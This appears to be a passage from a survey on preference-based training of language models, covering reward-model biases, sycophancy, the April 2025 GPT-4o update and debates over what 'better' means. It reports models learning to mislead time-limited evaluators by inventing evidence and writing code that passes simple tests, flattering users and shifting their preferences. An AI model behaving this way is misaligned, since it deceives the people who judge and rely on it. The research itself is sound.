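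*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote responses to make them longer, turn them into lists, or add jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

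The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent. People also mostly preferred lists, and the reward models' choice differed from the majority's on only about 13 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, it differed on more than half. The average across all five features was 39.4 per cent, though some disagreement is unavoidable, since a second panel of three people would also have disagreed with the first on some pairs.

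Lists were also favoured in the reward models' training data, where a response with list formatting beat one without it 65.5 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these human choices, but the data include OffsetBias, a dataset largely generated by language models. They did not train a policy, so their evidence covers only the reward models.

### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people miss mistakes when text sounds confident. They gave chatbots a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves.

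| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 responses per tone, so each of their figures rests on roughly 6 to 15 errors. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

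In another experiment, one group rated the overall quality of 900 responses while a different group marked ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, which suggests that people's preferences are a weak check on facts. Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good responses may simply sound more confident.

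This evidence comes from annotators. Hosking and colleagues offer only a hint about trained policies. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating, but the models differed in many other ways and the researchers call the result preliminary. For reward models, the closest recent evidence comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that the models often gave a higher score to a version with jargon that merely made it sound expert, such as a rewrite that turned healthy blood pressure into "hemodynamic homeostasis".

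### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested trained policies on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code that had to pass an average of 34 tests.

Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after PPO.

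The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

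| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong responses accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clearer program written before PPO.

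Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than PPO itself. "Mislead" here describes the effect on evaluators, since nobody designed the training to deceive.

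Evaluators had only three minutes with a passage that takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Even before PPO, they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on a two-way choice, where guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people can't check a response properly, but not how common this is in ordinary chat. Its models, with about 7 billion parameters, were small even for 2024. Evaluators also judged responses one at a time instead of comparing two.

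### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied responses that agree with users at the expense of truth in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five chatbots then in use, which gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. The chatbots also often backed down when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

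To find out whether annotators had encouraged this, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 features. They then fitted a weight α to each feature:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses also did better.

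The researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned partly from AI judgments, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. Polish partly explains this, because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but they still lost 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred these fuller corrections overall, but less reliably on hard misconceptions.

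Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made a chatbot less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback more often. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so comparisons can't be its only source.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, from pretraining to release. Pretrained models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every version with later training did so to some extent. Later training starts with supervised fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that preference training caused the change. When the objection named another answer, most of these later versions dropped firmly held answers as often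 as loosely held ones.

Replacing annotators with language models could make the problem worse. People chose the flattering version in about half of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. Three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

The people who judged the misconceptions and the flattering rewrites were reading replies to someone else's message, and flattery may work better on the person being flattered. A user who describes a quarrel with a friend might rate a reply higher for taking his side, and might end up more certain that he was right and less willing to make up. Neither study tested for these effects.

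### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. It gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and a longer one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, particularly around users' mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

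In its short account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In the longer one, it described several changes to the use of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

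Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, which the update had also added to the reward, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that agrees more will do better in both training and the trial. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday.

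### When a preference counts as a bias

Calling a preference for length a bias requires a standard of quality other than the choice itself. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length can be a legitimate aim because longer answers may be more informative, and some users want them for that reason. Someone nervous about hurting a friend may also find B's gentleness useful. Only some of the studies make it possible to distinguish a mistaken choice from a difference in taste.

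| Evidence | Standard apart from the choice |
|---|---|
| Length (Singhal and colleagues) | None |
| Five rewritten features (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | None for people; their majority choice is the standard for reward models |
| Assertiveness (Hosking and colleagues) | Factual errors, as judged by the researchers |
| Misconceptions (Sharma and colleagues) | Whether the user's claim is true |
| Feedback on users' writing (Sharma and colleagues) | None for quality, only that feedback should not depend on the user's attachment to the text |
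| Reading and programming (Wen and colleagues) | Answer keys and program tests |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | The company's written principles and its own judgment |

The clearest cases of bias are those where people accept a false statement because it sounds confident or because a model has argued for it well, since they were trying to identify the truth and got it wrong. A reward model can also be called biased when its preferences differ from people's choices. By that standard, the reward models' preference for jargon is a bias even if nobody knows which text is better, but their preference for lists mostly is not, because people shared it.

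Sycophancy is harder to classify. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that the word suggests insincere flattery for gain, and that research on it has not evaluated how people perceive the responses. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Giving an author warmer feedback may also be tactful if it still mentions the main problems, as response B eventually does.

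### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction changes the statistics and leaves the model alone. Chatbot Arena, for example, has published rankings that control for length and formatting. The method adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ × difference in style)

The weight γ comes from the same choices. Suppose one chatbot's longer answers beat another's 60 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.41, and the extra length alone is worth 0.23. The remaining gap of 0.18 corresponds to a win rate of 54 per cent, which estimates how the chatbots would compare if they wrote at the same length. But the formula can't separate padding from useful detail, so it may remove real quality along with the style. If annotators prefer B because it is gentle, and a gentle answer takes more words, the correction penalises B for the gentleness they liked.

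Correcting the reward model has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62. Adjustments to PPO, such as a penalty on length, either left responses longer than before PPO or made training fail.

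Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which they inserted an unwanted feature into the rejected response and kept it labelled as rejected. This reduced the reward models' overall disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent without lowering the average score on the RewardBench test. Disagreement fell mainly for vagueness and jargon, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the extra examples overcorrected. Before training a reward model against a feature, a developer should measure how often people choose responses that have it.

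Expert annotators help most when a response can be factually wrong. When Hosking and colleagues checked responses themselves, they found many errors that crowdworkers had missed, and they recommend using trained, well-motivated annotators or collecting several judgments per response. Extra judgments are less useful if a confident tone misleads every annotator. Experts also can't settle whether a user should prefer a blunt response to a tactful one.

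Giving evaluators more time should make checking easier, but it may not stop a policy from learning to mislead people. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models for the reading task learned from evaluators with no time limit, and the policy trained with it still became better at misleading people who had three minutes. Tools also fall short if the policy can pass the checks that people usually run, as it did with the programmers' simple tests. A probe, which automatically looks for signs of a fault in a model's internal activity, was almost perfect on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code on cue, but little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models. Where answer keys or thorough tests exist, rewarding correctness directly is better.

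Developers rarely have correct answers against which to check advice and conversation. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term ratings could catch advice that users come to regret, but they will miss bad advice that users never recognise as bad.

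## Whether preference is the right standard for "better"

Even if measurement and aggregation worked perfectly, so that the developer knew which response to the business-plan prompt people like best, that response might not be the best one. People can like advice that harms them, and the advice also affects a friend who never sees it.

Economists have long argued about a similar gap. In revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, choice comes first and a preference is only a formal description of it. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that this confuses what people choose with what they think is better, since they also choose out of duty or consideration for others. For example, an annotator might choose the gentle response B because approving of it seems kinder, even if she would want the blunt response A for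 herself.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the objectives, values or norms behind them. In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple but takes an apple when there are two. She is following a rule of good manners, though her choices look like a reversed preference between an apple and nothing. An annotator might likewise prefer A to B until she sees response C, which asks whether the friend has already committed to the plan. If that question makes her realise that a flat verdict could come too late, she may switch to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her switch can only count as noise, although she had a good reason for it.

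### Five standards, three responses

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Other writers add the norms of the assistant's role, and developers now publish their own specifications. The main candidates give different results for A, B and C.

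| Meaning of "better" | A plausible winner | What a developer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| What the user picks now | B, if he dreads the conversation | His choice |
| What he would pick on reflection | A, if he realises that B helps him put off the warning | What he would choose with more time and information |
| What serves his interests | A or B, depending on whether the friendship can take bluntness | What happens afterwards |
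| What a good assistant would do | C, if a good assistant doesn't guess at what matters | What people may expect of an assistant |
| What a written specification requires | Depends on the text and on who interprets it | How its rules apply to this case |

A developer can observe the user's present choice, and using it as the standard defers to the person who knows the friend. But Gabriel gives three reasons not to treat such choices as authoritative. People want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, so a user might like A because he hopes to see his friend humiliated. And people who have had few opportunities learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since someone can click on a link without benefiting from it.

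Reflection would correct some of these choices. In 1984 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote about people's preferences about their own preferences. The user may pick B every time and still wish he were someone who could give a friend bad news. A developer could ask him again a week later, or after explaining what B leaves until the fourth paragraph. But no one can observe what he would want if he were fully informed, so the developer has to estimate it. That estimate depends on a theory of what counts as good reasoning. Gabriel, following Hume, also points out that a fully informed person who reasons well could still have any goal, including a cruel one.

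Asking about reasons is one way to make reflection more concrete. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to use, and defines them as criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely means to something else. On this approach, the developer would ask the user what he paid attention to when he chose. An answer such as "whether she can still change course" is more useful than a click on A, because it also applies to prompts where the blunt answer would be wrong.

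A standard based on interests avoids some disputes about what people want. Gabriel thinks people broadly agree on the main parts of wellbeing, such as health, security, relationships and autonomy, and that an assistant guided by these interests would not help with self-harm. But something can be in a person's interest without being right. If the user runs a competing business, he may gain from his friend's failure, and an assistant that considered only his interests would help him keep quiet.

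### Judging a response as a response of its kind

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the norms of its role, and that preferences matter mainly as evidence of those norms. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and that it helps the user make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. In their view, it also puts the user's underlying values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and respects other people.

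Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe annotators have been judging by norms all along. An annotator who decides which response better follows the instructions is judging how good it is as a response of that kind, which philosophers call goodness-of-a-kind. She isn't reporting what she would want for herself or what would be best for the user's life as a whole. They therefore consider it a mistake to describe RLHF as alignment with anyone's preferences.

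That redescription fits InstructGPT's final evaluations well, because its annotators worked from definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless responses. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because voters write their own prompts and pick whichever answer they like. The redescription also leaves much unsettled. C allows for the user's uncertainty, but a user with two minutes before meeting his friend could reasonably call it unhelpful, and the ideal of a good assistant doesn't determine how much a delay should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the ideal for society to decide.

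They raise another problem that would remain even if a developer had to satisfy only one user. Some options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Philosophers test for this with a small improvement. Suppose the user can't rank A against B, because one favours frankness and the other the friendship. Let A⁺ be a copy of A with a typo corrected. If A and B were equally good, A⁺ would have to be better than B:

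r(A) = r(B) and r(A⁺) > r(A), so r(A⁺) > r(B)

But the user may well find A⁺ just as hard to rank against B, since the typo has nothing to do with his difficulty. Giving each response a single score can't represent this. That limitation doesn't matter much when people are willing to trade one quality against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning travel or doing mathematics homework, but advice about a friend is a harder case.

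### Preferences that the system can change

After a year of gentle answers like B, a user may find A rude, but after a year of answers like A, the same user may value frankness. Either way, the user would approve of the assistant that shaped their taste.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which a person's reward function depends on his state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to see more. The original Bob rates the first exposure at −100, and the converted Bob rates each later one at +100. The system's best behaviour depends on which Bob's ratings the developer adds up. Below, θ₀ is Bob's state of mind at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end.

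| Objective | Ratings used | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R(θ_t), by Bob as he is at each step | Converts him if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Sum of R(θ_H), by Bob as he ends up | Converts him even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Sum of R(θ₀), by Bob as he was | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he began as one |
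| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible Bob must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Nothing |

Using the person's initial preferences seems the safest of these, but it can also go wrong. In another example, Derek wants most of all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either can encourage unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system is often of little use.

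The mathematics can't show which influence is legitimate, because the same numbers could describe a system that introduces Bob to a difficult kind of music instead of conspiracy theories. Many people would be glad that this system changed his taste. Teaching and therapy also change what people want, often for the better.

Carroll and colleagues place ordinary RLHF for language models close to the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a response after it has affected them, so flattery or an authoritative tone can win the comparison. They also list RLHF under an objective that covers only one step ahead. The analogy with Bob has limits, because PPO trains against a fixed reward model, and a policy gets no reward for changing a real user's tastes over months. The risk grows when a developer trains on ratings from people who already use the assistant, as OpenAI did before it withdrew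 its GPT-4o update. Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple and involve no real users, so they show that the incentive can arise but not how strong it is in practice.

### Three disputes over "helpful"

People may disagree about whether A or B is more helpful for any of three reasons. They may define "helpful" differently, for example if only one of them would count a response that comforts the user but leaves his friend worse off. They may agree that helpful advice leads the friend to a better decision, but disagree about whether an annotator's click after a minute's reading is good evidence of that. Or they may agree on both the definition and the evidence, but disagree about whether the company, the user or the public should have the final say.

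Measurement research mostly addresses the indicator. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, divide the validity of a measurement into several parts, some of which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out in a study of language models used as judges. Applied to helpfulness, they suggest specific checks:

- Content validity: does the annotator's choice cover everything relevant, including the effect on the friend?
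- Convergent validity: do her choices agree with other measures of helpfulness, such as what users report a month later?
- Discriminant validity: do her choices also follow something they shouldn't, such as length?
- Predictive validity: do responses that win comparisons lead to better conversations with friends?

A reward model could predict every held-out choice and still fail every item on the list.

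Better measurement can't settle the definition, however. Jacobs and Wallach argue that debates about fairness in computing often seem to be about which formula to use when they are really about what fairness means. They call fairness an essentially contested construct, adapting a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie used in 1956 for concepts such as art and democracy. Such words express approval and cover several qualities at once, and people who use them competently keep disagreeing, each with reasons, about how to apply them.

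"Helpful" fits this description only partly. Some disagreement about it comes from the kind of ambiguity that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, which clearer instructions could remove. Disagreement is harder to resolve when annotators agree that response A is more informative and response B more supportive, but still disagree about which is more helpful. More precise instructions would then only identify where they disagree. A company can define "helpful" for its own product, but its claim that a new model is "more helpful" then holds only under that definition.

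Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, make a more political criticism of the word "alignment". They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that unite people because they have no fixed meaning. Almost everyone can support aligning AI with human values as long as no one specifies which values. Once a project writes instructions and hires annotators, someone has to specify them, which means choosing whose values to use.

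Kirk and colleagues classify datasets by two decisions the developer makes: whether to ask about quality in general or about named traits such as honesty, and whether to define the terms in detail or leave annotators to interpret them. These decisions are independent. For example, the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues asked the general question of which summary is best, but defined "good" in detail. Developers don't always keep to one approach. Ziegler and colleagues called the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discussed averaging away the "noise" in people's labels. If judgments are subjective, some of that noise reflects annotators' actual opinions.

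People agree about many cases of helpfulness, so the claim that "helpful" is an empty word goes too far. Hardly anyone would call a reply helpful if it invented the price of a flight. The disputes are about cases like A and B.

### The case for using preferences anyway

Leike, Krueger and colleagues claimed in 2018 that learning rewards from human feedback is agnostic about the ethical paradigm, the user's preferences and the legal or social framework, provided that people supply enough feedback (quoted by Lambert and colleagues). This is attractive because engineers don't have to settle moral philosophy first, and fixing a flaw in the values doesn't require a new algorithm. A hospice and a start-up accelerator could use the same software, with different annotators and instructions, to train one assistant that favours B and another that favours A.

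Gabriel doubts a broader version of this claim, the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits moral theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. It suits rights less well, since a right is supposed to hold even when overriding it would produce more good. If a response that helps the user deceive his friend loses 2 points for dishonesty but gains 3 for being easy to use, it wins by a point. The developer can increase the penalty, but a score learned from comparisons has no natural way to represent a rule that nothing may outweigh. Some methods, such as *Safe RLHF*, add a limit on harm, but a limit on average harm still permits an occasional serious case.

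So the method is neutral about much of the content but less neutral about its form. Even neutrality about content wouldn't relieve a developer of responsibility. Lambert and colleagues reply to Leike's group that an organisation building an application with RLHF has to state which ethics it used, whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

A more modest defence is that a working definition can be useful without being final. People measured temperature with thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature is, and the measurements helped them find out. Defining "better" as "what trained annotators choose" could help in a similar way. People came to trust thermometers as different instruments agreed and their readings fitted into reliable laws, which suggests testing preference data against other measures too. Some of these tests have gone well. For example, training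 InstructGPT on comparisons also made its answers more truthful on a separate benchmark. But the same kind of training has also produced longer answers and more convincing errors.

Defenders can add that most preference training has little to do with deep values. Lambert writes that practitioners aim to improve performance on specific skills, not to match specific values. Even Ghafouri and colleagues have few doubts about comparisons where one response is clearly better. A theory of human flourishing would not help anyone choose between a clear explanation of photosynthesis and a muddled one. This is probably the best practical argument for the method, although style and substance can be hard to separate. Sycophancy, for example, can result from many small choices that each seem to be about tone.

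The strongest moral argument for preferences is that every other standard lets someone overrule the user. If a user asks for gentle advice and the company decides that something else is in his interest, it is treating an adult as unable to judge his own affairs. This is a serious concern, and it should make developers slow to override choices that mainly affect the person making them. But it supports following the user's own preferences, while standard RLHF follows those of annotators who have never met him. The argument therefore better supports letting users give instructions, or personalising the assistant, than training every assistant on the choices of a few dozen contractors.

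### Whether the substitutes remove the judgment

Developers have several sources of reward besides preferences. Each raises the question of who, if anyone, still has to decide what "better" means.

Checkable rewards come closest to removing the decision about what counts as better. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, a program can check the response against it without consulting anyone's preferences. Even then, people choose the problems and decide that a correct answer is enough. In 2025, DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with only rule-based rewards, and its responses mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance, and justified the change by saying that it matched human preferences. The business-plan prompt has no answer key. A developer could check whether the friendship and the business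 survived, but someone would have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

Rubrics extend checking to open-ended responses by dividing quality into items. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each is worth a number of points, and a language model decides which criteria a response meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for training and found that this worked better than asking a language model for one overall rating. Part of their evidence came from HealthBench, so they measured some of the gain with another rubric.

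A small invented rubric for the business-plan prompt shows where the judgment goes.

| Item | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main weakness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suggests what to say | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Finds out what the friend wants | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Takes more than 200 words | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 6 | 3 |

B wins, but A would win if the penalty for length were 4 points instead of 2, and C would win if finding out what the friend wants were worth 7. Whoever writes the rubric therefore makes the decision that annotators would otherwise make one pair at a time. That can be an improvement, because a physician can read a weight of 5 and object to it, which she can't do with a weight hidden inside a reward model.

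Under constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses according to written principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome this as a step towards openly naming norms as the target. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, wants its model to care about users' long-term wellbeing, and accepts the kinds of reliance on the model that a person would endorse on reflection. The constitution combines several of the rival standards but doesn't determine the choice between A and B, so the model that applies its principles has to weigh them, using habits learned from human text and earlier training. Those habits may be poor. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges chose flattering responses more often than people did, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* questions whether such judges measure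 what researchers think they measure.

Published specifications have the same strength and the same gap. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users, and to act as a firm sounding board when someone wants feedback on an idea. That seems to count against B, but a reader could also conclude that the rule doesn't apply, because B praises the friend, not the user, and the user didn't ask for feedback on an idea of his own. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by generating requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and giving them to 12 leading models. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence often pointed to contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. Language models that checked responses against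 the same specification also disagreed about which ones complied.

Public input addresses the dispute over authority more directly than the other substitutes. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave in value-laden cases and compared their views with its Model Spec. It found broad agreement and changed the document in response to some of the differences. Someone still had to choose the cases, recruit the participants and combine their answers. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way of combining them. OpenAI also decided which differences would lead to changes. According to Coyne, a representative group has authority only if the company agrees to be bound by the group's choices, and OpenAI treated these people's views as advice.
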